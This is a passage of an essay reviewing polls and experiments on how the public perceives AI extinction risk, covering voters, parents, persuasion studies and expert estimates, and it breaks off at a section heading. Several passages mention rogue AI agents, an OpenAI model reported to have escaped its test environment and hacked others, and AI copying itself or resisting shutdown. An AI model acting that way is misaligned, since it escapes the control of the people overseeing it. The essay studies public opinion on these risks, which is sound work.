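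Offering a middle option makes a more visible difference. Gallup (2026) let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, while 39% said it does more harm than good. Quinnipiac reported no such option, and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good. Gallup asked about society in general and Quinnipiac about people's day-to-day lives, but many of those who told Quinnipiac they expected more harm would probably have chosen a middle option if they could. Quinnipiac's figure had hardly changed since March, when Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found 55%, despite a summer of news about AI agents going out of control.

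It also matters who paid for a poll. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours tighter regulation, commissioned a survey in June 2026 that included a question about government testing of new models. Before answering, respondents read that the tests would cover whether AI could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks (published questionnaire, AIPI 2026). The description is accurate, but it leaves people thinking about those three dangers when they answer that question and the next one.

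A sponsor's interests don't always show in the results. The Existential Risk Observatory exists to warn people about risks like AI, but when it asked an open question about what might end the world, without mentioning AI, the shares who named AI were 7% and 11%. A neutral newspaper that asks whether people are concerned about AI ending the world will get a far higher number.

### Shallow worry, or nothing to vote for

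Jain's title says that a quarter of voters think AI could end humanity "and don't care", but the poll found only that these voters cared more about two other issues. A voter with a sick husband and a rent increase may rank both above AI and still worry about it.

Jain's explanation is milder than his title. He thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Voters in his poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which he says are already the most exposed to AI. He compares AI with abortion. Most Americans opposed ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but polls did not show how much ending it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. If he is right, the worry is shallow for now but could deepen very quickly.

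The polls after The Argument's partly test that prediction, because they followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, which Quinnipiac mentions at the start of its September report. Concern was high that autumn when pollsters asked about AI directly, but 1% of Cygnal's voters named AI, and the 3% in NBC's October poll named data centres. Either the warnings were not the sort of crisis Jain has in mind, because nobody's family had been hurt, or concern about AI does not turn into votes as easily as concern about abortion did.

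Another explanation is that people are worried but can't see what to do about it. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the webinar Mills covered that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". When the Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, about AI, he brought up the film *The Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

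Voters who wanted to act would also have had trouble finding a candidate. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better on the issue. A political network with about $100 million, backed by Silicon Valley investors and a co-founder of OpenAI, supported candidates in both parties. Reason suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres by election day, so a voter who hated data centres gained little by switching parties. An issue can matter a great deal to voters and still decide few votes if the candidates agree about it.

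If powerlessness is the explanation, people should act when someone gives them a way to. They did so on data centres. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on the subject in November. Regulation is also popular, with 86% in Quinnipiac's poll saying they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But the local votes may have been mostly about water, noise and bills, and it is easy to support a rule when the burden falls on someone else.

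This explanation has a more serious problem. Telling a pollster that AI is your top issue takes a few seconds and requires no candidate or power. One might expect someone who believed that AI would probably kill her family soon to at least say so, even if she felt helpless.

She might not, because people tend to take "issue" to mean something politicians could deal with. Nearly everyone expects to die of old age or disease, but hardly anyone gives ageing as a reason for their vote. Nuclear war is a closer comparison. Two-thirds of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, but nuclear weapons haven't decided an American election in a long time. Nobody infers from this that those people don't mind about nuclear war, since they have lived with the danger for decades and have no obvious way to vote against it.

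Both explanations probably hold for some voters, but the figures fit shallow belief somewhat better. In The Argument's poll, people who expected extinction ranked AI high about as often as people who did not. Powerlessness could explain that only if it kept nearly all of those who expected extinction from ranking AI high, including those who could easily have done so. It seems more likely that many who say extinction is "likely" mean something vague or far off, and have never connected it with their own children. That would also help explain why Coleman's participants gave extinction such a low priority.

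Pollsters could separate the explanations by also asking people who think AI extinction is likely when they expect it, whether they think any government could prevent it, and whether they would change their vote for a candidate who promised to try. A father who expects it in about twenty years, thinks no government could prevent it, and would still change his vote if he believed the candidate is frightened and sees no way to prevent it, while one who doesn't know but guesses it is centuries away was not thinking about his family when he called it likely.

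## The reasons people give

On 28 September 2026, CNN published *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a report about parents who feared that AI could end humanity before their children grew up. It begins with Molly Kinder walking home after dropping her children off at elementary school. She stopped abruptly while reading posts on her phone from AI insiders who warned that the technology could cause human extinction.

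The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg published a translation of the report. Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three, had left her research job at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, to start an organisation concerned with AI's effect on jobs. She knew a lot about what AI might do to society, but she told CNN that she reacted at once as a mother. Ever since she had children, she said, her first task had been to keep them alive, as it is for any parent or animal. She said this was the first time she had been truly afraid of something outside her control. She cleared her schedule that morning and wrote about her fear in a long series of posts.

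Kinder describes almost exactly what the forum commenter had in mind, without using any moral theory. But her information came from AI insiders. She had been a mother for years and had worked on AI professionally, and neither had frightened her like this before. Her love for her children explains why the news frightened her. It doesn't explain why she believed the news, and since it presumably did not grow that morning, it can't by itself explain why she became afraid then.

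She is also hardly one of the "ordinary folks". Liz Black, a 41-year-old writer who lives outside Philadelphia, comes closer. Before she had her son, who is now three and a half, she thought hard about climate change and did not think about superintelligent computers at all. Now she says the worry is like a constant low noise in the background. She feels that a few companies are holding everyone hostage, and she tries to concentrate on her son.

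A therapist from North Carolina, who asked CNN not to name her, travelled to Washington with Pause AI US, a group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI. There she held up a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter, asked congressional staff what they were doing about the threat, and ended every meeting in tears.

If these women are right about themselves, love of family is enough to make some people afraid of AI, and enough to send at least one of them to Congress. We can't tell from them how common the motive is, because a reporter who looks for frightened parents will find some. CNN also spoke to Julie Scelfo, a mother of three who founded Mothers Against Media Addiction and is more concerned about what technology does to children's education and mental health. People who aren't parents can be frightened too. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal,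 has worried about the risk for more than fifteen years, and it is part of the reason he has no children.

### Whether parents worry more than other people

If having children makes people afraid of AGI, parents should be more worried than everyone else. Pollsters usually break down results on AI and extinction by age, sex and party, not by parenthood, so the nearest comparison comes from questions about AI in general. YouGov's *Parents of children under 18 are more likely to say parents should* draws on two American surveys from spring 2026, with about 1,100 people in each.

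| Answer | Parents of children under 18 | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful about advances in AI | 34% | 21% |
| Excited about advances in AI | 28% | 13% |
| AI will have a positive effect on their own life | 44% | 27% |
| A great deal of trust in AI to give accurate information | 21% | 8% |
| A good idea for parents to let children use AI tools | 30% | 13% |

Parents were more favourable on every line. Among all adults, 31% expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives, which implies that parents made up roughly a quarter of that sample, or about 260 people. With that many parents, a 17-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

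The difference isn't due to fathers alone. Mothers were less favourable than fathers, but 24% of them thought it a good idea to let children use AI tools, compared with 13% of other adults of both sexes. Age may explain some of it, since most parents of school-age children are between their late twenties and their fifties, while the other adults include most of the country's pensioners. Parents may also be more used to AI: 39% of them had asked it for advice on a personal matter, compared with 25% of all adults.

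None of these questions were about extinction, and a mother can let her son use a chatbot for homework and still dread superintelligence. But the figures do make it less likely that being a parent makes people more alarmed about AI in general.

Mothers' greater worry about AI may not mean that they are more protective than fathers. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) covers 746 British parents with children under 30. Among mothers, 56% were worried about how AI might affect their child's career and 9% were excited, compared with 43% and 22% of fathers. In the same survey, 18% of all women and 30% of all men agreed that AI is positive for humanity, while 44% of women and 35% of men disagreed. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between mothers and fathers is not much larger than the one between women and men in general. CNN's report suggested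 that the fear had hit mothers especially hard. If so, part of the reason may be that women are warier of AI whether or not they have children.

The family explanation also fits poorly with the views of younger adults. In the AP-NORC poll, according to the Los Angeles Times, people under 30 expressed more concern than people over 60, though the over-60s are far more likely to have children and grandchildren. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern about AI in daily life was still rising among Americans under 30 in June 2026, whereas most of the increase among older people came between 2021 and 2023. Pew's headline links young people's wariness to jobs, which makes sense for people with their whole careers ahead of them. But these results concern the pace of AI and its place in daily life, and in the Russian survey about losing control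 of AI, older people worried more.

If a good poll did find that parents fear extinction no more than anyone else, that would count against the idea that people need children of their own to feel the fear. It would hardly count against the commenter's broader version, which mentioned "everybody they love". YouGov's "other adults" include grandmothers whose children have left home, and a man with no children may have a husband and two sisters. If the broader version is right, we should expect hardly any difference between parents and others. But nearly everyone loves somebody, so love can't explain why some people worry about AGI and others don't.

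Krueger's decision suggests another problem with the comparison. If the people most afraid of the future decide against having children, those who become parents will seem calmer than average, even if having a baby makes each of them more anxious. Researchers could avoid this problem by surveying the same people before and after their first child is born.

### What parents fear for their children

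Parents worry about what technology will do to their children, but they usually aren't worried that it will kill them. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 79% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on children's development, and 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked American voters with children at home what worried them about their children's future. The most common answers were health (51%), crime (50%) and the quality of education (47%). AI's effect on their children's job prospects came lower, at 38%, level with the country's political direction and well above climate change (21%). Toscano and Stone give no figure for AI as a danger to children's lives. They published in January 2026, before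 that summer's incidents with AI agents, so parents might answer differently now.

Other surveys of parents are also mostly about money and school. Capita's *Parents Fear AI, But the Risk to Families Is Not Evenly Distributed* (2025) reports a poll in which 44% of Americans with children under 12 expected AI to reduce their family's long-term economic security and 19% expected it to increase it. The Institute for Family Studies' *Parents support pausing AI in schools by 3 to 1* is about classrooms. One father told Toscano and Stone that ChatGPT had turned his teenage daughter against her family. He said he hated everything about AI. His reason was love for his child, but he was describing something that had already happened in his family.

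Stephanie Stewart, a junior-high science teacher in Utah who spoke to the Associated Press, is a similar case. She uses AI to create assignments but is deeply concerned about its effects on children. "You've got to protect kids," she said, and then talked about teenagers and privacy. She needed no theory to say this, but in the remarks AP quoted, she did not suggest that AI might kill her pupils.

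The commenter, then, seems to be right about what motivates many parents but wrong about which danger worries them. That danger affects which policies they will support. A mother who worries that a chatbot will befriend her son wants age limits, and may have no opinion about whether developers should test a model for signs that it would resist being shut down.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns centred on existential risk have failed to keep people mobilised. The researchers blame several barriers, including people's reluctance to think about death and their tendency to underestimate exponential growth. Another is the absence of "self-referential anchors", meaning that nothing in the message connects the danger to the listener's own life. Kinder had that connection because she read the warnings moments after hugging her child.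 Her reaction and the therapist's show that a warning about extinction can move a parent to act. They don't show that it would move many people or keep them active for long, which Trippenbach and colleagues doubt.

### Jobs, control and the companies

Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who mentioned *The Terminator* to the Associated Press, put jobs first, including his own. He could picture "a train of self-driving trucks" running up and down the interstate day and night. In a YouGov survey (2026), 64% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, and 36% of workers were at least somewhat concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. People who fear for their jobs have much less reason to care whether a future system could escape human control than people who fear for their children's lives.

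People also say they fear losing control of AI, which sounds closer to what AGI researchers worry about. In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a campaign volunteer with about 160 hours of experience persuading voters described canvassing in New York for Alex Bores, a Democratic primary candidate whom AI safety advocates favoured. About 90% of the voters approached stayed for the full conversation, and the volunteer could say things like "we could lose control over it" without putting them off. A year earlier, the volunteer would have expected to hear that AI was a bubble or just a word predictor.

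One reader replied that voters probably meant something else by it. The reader argued that most hostility to AI is about how companies, governments and employers use it, and that ordinary people already have no control over them. Another reader had found that people ask both whether AI will take their job and whether it will take over the world, but take the first question more seriously.

The volunteer's method can't settle who is right, because the volunteer supplied the reason and the voters agreed with it. The volunteer reports not asking voters whether extinction worried them more than unemployment, and also thought that talk of everyone dying soon would only discourage people. The report is decent evidence that college-educated voters in one district will listen to this subject, but little evidence of why they were worried.

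Surveys that offer a choice partly support the first reader. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. When Travis M. compared 16 concerns about AI for the website Clearer Thinking, participants worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. In open-ended interviews that YouGov conducted with an AI interviewer, the most emotionally charged topic was bad actors turning AI against the public. Still, a third of Americans is a lot of people, and a terrorist with an engineered virus could kill someone's children just as a rogue AI could.

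Many of these answers express distrust of the companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% did not have much. Stewart complained that the government was letting companies "do whatever they want". Some people also distrust anyone who might regulate AI. One woman in a focus group asked who was regulating the regulators. Some New Yorkers told an interviewer that they were concerned about AI but opposed treaties or laws to limit it, because they didn't trust other countries or politicians.

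Kinder, Black and Theusch have little in common, but all three talked about having no control. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, offered a general explanation in Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*. He said that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, and that AI causes great concern because we neither understand it nor feel in control of it. He compared it with flying, which people think is more dangerous than driving, although it is safer.

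If Hammitt is right, people's fear of AI is a poor guide to the size of the danger. But a new and uncontrolled risk can still be a large one. It is also sensible for a parent to object to a risk she can't control. She can make a car trip safer for her son by fastening his seat belt and driving slowly, but she can't inspect an AI laboratory.

### God and *The Terminator*

The New York interviews come from *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI*, whose author questioned people in New York and New Jersey, about half on their doorsteps and half in parks or on the street. Almost everyone was worried about superhuman AI becoming too powerful to control, but only "a couple" explicitly said they feared for their own or their children's lives. Even if the sample had been random, two people out of 101 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%. Others may have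 had the same fear without mentioning it, since the questionnaire was about what people thought should happen to AI. The author also admits to choosing which answers to read out and sometimes interpreting rambling replies, and worries that respondents could guess the interviewer's views.

Religion made at least one respondent less worried about losing control of superhuman AI. This person professed belief in God and said that if God willed it, AI should have more control. Other believers may be more worried because of their faith. In a 2023 poll reported by Business Insider, 32% of evangelical Christians strongly agreed that AI could be dangerous for society, compared with 24% of other Christians. But this gap may be partly political, since evangelicals vote heavily Republican and 70% of Donald Trump's voters in the same poll thought AI was a risk to civilisation, compared with 60% of Joe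 Biden's.

Toscano and Stone showed people five statements about AI. The most popular, with 60% agreeing, was Pope Leo XIV's call for the builders of AI to develop systems that reflect justice, solidarity and "a genuine reverence for life". The speakers weren't named, so the Pope's authority can't explain the result. The statement is hard to disagree with, and it is about how to build AI, not whether AI might kill us. Still, its popularity suggests that religious language about life puts few people off.

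A religious person who fears AGI because she thinks human life is sacred is relying on a fairly demanding principle. But she learned it in church as a child, long before she worried about AGI, so her case fits the claim about motives. The person who left the matter to God had an equally ordinary reason not to worry.

People mention films even more readily than faith. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI. The July script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, but conservatives did not find them convincing. The August script instead told how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, which horrified many participants. They brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

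The August script acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, so it partly prompted those comparisons. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds and doesn't report how many people took part, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to the incident. But its account is plausible, because participants had known the films for years and had still thought the danger far-fetched. The films helped them picture what might happen, and a real event gave them a reason to take it seriously. Theusch made a similar point about *The Terminator*, saying that people "relate to that".

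Films can also give people a badly wrong picture of the risk. Someone who expects the armed robots of *The Terminator* may not recognise the danger in software quietly copying itself to another company's servers.

In July, participants supported all six policies that Engagious put to them, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. One was a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, which someone may want because she distrusts the companies or because AI is threatening her job.

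## What information and arguments change

A voter can support a kill switch for AI without knowing why anyone might need one. But the forum commenter expected ordinary people to "come to understand" that AGI could kill their children, so it matters what worried people have understood and whether they worry more or less when they learn more.

People can understand the danger at a basic level without knowing how engineers train language models. They need only two ideas, that AI systems could pursue aims nobody intended and that people might be unable to stop them. Someone has both ideas if she can imagine a company telling an AI system to cut costs, and the system copying itself to other firms' computers because a shutdown would interrupt the job. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this outcome loss of control and defines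 it as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The definition also covers systems that do nothing to undermine control, but researchers have paid most attention to systems that undermine it without being designed to.

Misuse is a different danger, because an AI that helps a terrorist design a virus does what the terrorist wants. Someone who has considered only misuse has not yet seen why a company with good intentions might be dangerous too.

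In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about misuse and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. Even if everyone in that 33% was among the 73% concerned about human survival, more than half of the 73% (40% of Americans) did not choose agents as the greater worry.

These people may still understand the danger from autonomous systems but think that criminals and governments are more likely to cause harm. Someone who chose the agents may have been picturing *The Terminator*. The question measures which danger worries people more, and that is only a rough guide to what they understand.

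*Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues arguments that speakers on both sides make about AI risk. Some pessimists complain that people do not "viscerally grasp" the danger and are complacent because no catastrophe has happened yet. A sceptical argument in the catalogue is that a century of fiction has taught people to expect a robot takeover, so their fear is cultural conditioning. If both are right, many people, calm and worried alike, have bad reasons for how they feel. But these are speakers' opinions about the public, not measurements of it.

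### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports on four small polls by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The polls covered about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

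One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. The researchers introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, though it ranked third from the bottom at raising their estimates. Neither rank means much, because there were only about 45 people per argument and the average ratings all fell between 2 and 3. Still, the real arguments did not beat the dummy by a wide margin, as they should have.

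Individual answers were often just as puzzling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their risk estimate from 26% to zero. AI Impacts calls the polls "small and scrappy", so they can't refute the claim about understanding, but they suggest that many people who call an argument compelling have not followed it.

In the largest poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. If people were equally likely to move either way, a gap that wide would appear by chance about 6% of the time. The real arguments raised estimates by only about 1.3 points on average. Arguments about human processes getting out of hand, such as dangerous tools or the speed of change, did better than arguments about powerful new agents with bad aims. This fits Quinnipiac's finding that more people fear misuse. An argument from expert opinion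 did worst. One reader suggested that its example of an expert estimate, 5%, lowered the estimates of people who had started higher.

The first poll, of 40 people, also listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 participants lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. This counts somewhat against the commenter's claim about people who "think seriously" about AGI, since serious thought includes hearing the other side. But ending the page with objections favours the sceptical side, and the same reader proposed following each objection with a reply.

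### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares could reply to objections when he spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarised the book's case for about 13 minutes, then took questions for about 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and for about 13 more from the audience. One counterargument Kestin raised was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to interpret human values.

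Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both polls. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming companies carried on largely unimpeded. They also said how confident they were, and whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

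The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, although 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, while 29 went up and 6 went down. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority had little room to rise because it started at 93%, and it ended at 96%. Strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

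The people who had heard least about the subject moved most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

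The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers left more worried than the experts. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to use Kestin's counterarguments. That is possible, but only two experts changed their answers. The poll also asked about earlier exposure only after the event, so someone whom Soares had just alarmed might well have decided that she had known only "a little" before. This could account for part of the pattern.

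The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed with the statement about global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a national YouGov poll in 2023. The results therefore don't show how the general public would respond.

There was also no control group that answered the questions before and after an unrelated lecture, so the six-point rise can't be credited to the arguments. Some people may have wanted to please the speaker or been influenced by the mood of the room. Forty people answered only the first poll, and if they left because they were unimpressed, the true average change was smaller. Among the 15 who had heard a little, nine went up and none went down, so the evening probably did affect them, though the cause could have been Soares's reasoning or his manner.

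The survey is evidence of what the audience believed, but not of how well they understood it, because nobody asked them to describe how AI might escape control. Kestin and Soares interpret the rise in confidence as "greater clarity", but people can feel surer after an hour with an articulate speaker and still be unable to explain what he said.

### Headlines, videos and a real incident

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants, all conducted in the United States except for part of one in Britain. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to a control group that read nothing or to one of three groups that read five news headlines with short lead texts. The headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's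 benefits, depending on the group. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Readers of the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi describe the result as increased concern, but they asked how likely AI was to cause the harm or be capable of causing it, and readers can raise their answer to that question without feeling more worried.

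They mainly wanted to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, and they found no consistent sign of this. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm, by 0.18 points, though the third did not clearly confirm this. But in the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed significance after correction, and the third experiment did not replicate it. Even people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms were more likely than extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that funding and regulators' attention might still shift, which an experiment on individual readers can't detect.

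Readers can learn from five headlines that AI might escape control, but headlines have little room to explain how. Those who raised their ratings probably accepted the claim on trust.

Studies of longer material report larger effects but have weaker designs. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, published in March 2023, reports before-and-after surveys of 500 Americans and Dutch people who read an article or watched a video about the danger. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos worked better than articles. A later study by the same group, *AI x-risk in the news*, found that concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after an item from *The Economist*. In a pilot survey by Noah Wilson, 79% of respondents said that about three minutes of material had made them more concerned.

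Wilson's respondents judged their own change, and people often tell a researcher that his material worked. The Existential Risk Observatory's 2023 study had no control group. It asked people to list likely causes of extinction, gave them material about AI, and asked again. On average, 40% then ranked AI higher or named it for the first time. Many people would be expected to do so minutes after watching a film on the subject. The study did not check whether they would still name AI a month later, which would be more informative.

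The same organisation has also asked its open question without showing people anything first. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share naming AI among three likely causes of extinction was 7% in December 2022, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026. Each figure comes from a few hundred members of an online panel, not the US public as a whole, but the rise from 24% to 34% is larger than chance would usually produce. The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and the summer's rogue agents caused this rise. If so, the 9% that Rethink Priorities found in Britain in 2024 is probably out of date.

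Engagious's August focus groups showed how such an incident can affect people within a single session. Most participants had not heard about the escaped OpenAI model, so they were reacting to the story itself rather than to weeks of news coverage. The story gave them a concrete case of both parts of the minimal grasp, since a system had acted outside its task and had got past the barriers meant to hold it. Participants rejected many of the benefits promised in a rival script, such as exponential gains in health and longevity, so they were not simply ready to believe any large claim about AI.

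### Facts about AI and reasons to care

A case for concern about AGI needs factual arguments about what AI could do, for example that it might resist being switched off. It also needs moral arguments about why that would matter, for example that people who may live in a million years matter as much as we do. If the commenter is right, ordinary people mainly need the factual arguments, because they already have the moral reasons.

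*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) sets out the arguments that AI Impacts used. One of them is much like Nanda's and ends with highly competent AI systems largely controlling the future. Every step in this argument is a prediction, and Grace and Young leave readers to supply their own reasons for caring about the outcome.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. One theme was children, so the study seems at first to have tested moral reasons. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

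But each theme also described a different danger. In focus groups, people who talked about children brought up two teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. When "children" beats "existential risk", we can't tell whether people care more about children or find that danger more believable. The method also gives only relative scores, so a message can rank last and still persuade people. Messages about children ranked second even among people without children, which gives the commenter some support because the appeal isn't limited to parents. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for their psychological explanations of why extinction messages fail.

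Rethink Priorities' *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* comes closer to a moral comparison. Rethink Priorities found that the public consistently liked "longtermism" less than other terms and liked "global catastrophic risk reduction" fairly well. Specific causes such as AI safety also did better than the broad ideas of effective altruism and longtermism. But people can dislike a word and still accept the idea behind it. The results may depend on the wording, because a commenter on Alexander's essay, *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, cited other Rethink tests in which longtermism and existential risk did about equally well and AI risk did worse.

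| Study | What differed | Facts or moral reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Which argument people read | Facts |
| Harvard survey | Before and after one event | Mainly facts |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Extinction, immediate harms, benefits or no headlines | Facts |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Before and after an article or video | Mainly facts |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which of six dangers a message described | Both at once |
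| Rethink Priorities | Names and descriptions of causes and movements | Partly moral, but a test of labels |

People who reject the case for concern often seem to do so because they have other priorities. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines objections to the same global-priority statement that the Harvard audience rated. In earlier research, 59% of the public had agreed with the statement and 26% had disagreed. When people who disagreed explained why, their most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. This disagreement may be partly factual rather than purely moral, since someone who thinks AI has almost no chance of killing anyone will naturally put the climate first.

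### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published experiment appears to give everyone the same facts about AGI and vary only the reason to care. The closest experiment is about climate change. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) assigned American parents to read about two possible climates in 2050, one after strong policies and one without. Some read a plain report. Others read the same content as an AI-written letter from a stranger living in 2050 or from their own child, with the child's name and age.

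Both letters increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on parents' support for climate policies or their willingness to donate a 50-cent bonus. The letter from their own child did no better than the stranger's. The analysis covers only the 1,654 parents who opened both scenarios, including 659 from the report group and 480 from the child's-letter group. The parents who persisted with the letters were probably the keener ones, which should have biased the results in the letters' favor.

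This result is evidence against the view that family appeals work better than impartial ones, but it may not carry over to AGI. Most parents have heard about climate change for years and had probably already thought about what it would mean for their children. A letter dated 2050 also implies that the child is still alive then, while a warning about extinction would have to describe a future in which the child is dead.

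An AGI version could start with a page on how AI systems might come to pursue unintended aims, with the best objections and replies. One group would read only this page. Each of four other groups would read the page and a different short paragraph, about the people they love, the work of their ancestors, the future people who may never live, or the duty to produce the greatest total welfare. A sixth group would read something unrelated. A seventh would read only the paragraph about loved ones, and an eighth only the one about future people.

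*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations in which an AI system reduces people's belief in conspiracy theories, shows why it helps to add and remove parts one at a time. When the researchers removed the system's stated aim of persuading but kept its facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by about 12 points. Every version that kept the facts almost certainly retained at least half of the full effect. By contrast, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment that assigned AI experts to passages by different writers, so style and subject changed along with the argument.

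Participants in the AGI experiment should say how likely they think the danger is and how much it worries them, and rank it against healthcare and poverty. They should also be able to give away part of their payment. To test understanding, researchers should ask them to explain in their own words how the harm could happen. People who don't know which text each participant read should mark the answers. Researchers should repeat all of this a month later, without a reminder.

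The differences may be small. In Syropoulos's experiment, the effects of the letter and the longtermist text on felt responsibility differed by 0.15 standard deviations. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size after a month, researchers need about 930 people still taking part in each group, or roughly 7,500 across eight groups. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that in total.

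The commenter's claim about motives would gain support if the paragraph about loved ones raised concern at least as much as the one about future people, or if the facts alone raised concern and none of the paragraphs added to it. In the second case, readers would have supplied the reasons themselves. Testing the claim about understanding requires the written explanations. If readers are more worried a month later but no better at explaining how AI could cause the harm, the text has frightened them without teaching them much.

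## How expert estimates compare with the public's

Machine-learning researchers already know how AI systems work, so their answers should show whether people who understand the technology worry less about it. But experts differ widely in their knowledge and interests.

Machine-learning authors publish research on building AI systems, often on topics far from AGI, such as reading X-rays. Safety researchers study how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Superforecasters have an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars, but may know little about AI. Staff at the leading AI companies work with models that outsiders have not seen.

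Each group could be biased. People who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in safety, so safety researchers' high estimates partly reflect who applied. Machine-learning authors may lean the other way, because someone who expected AI to kill everyone might have chosen another career. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions this possibility, but adds that seeing the technical difficulties up close could raise their estimates. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record on human extinction. Company staff may know the most, but the firms they describe pay them. In an interview with the nonprofit Palisade Research, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious because an AI laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva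 existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on Palisade's interviews.

### What machine-learning authors told AI Impacts

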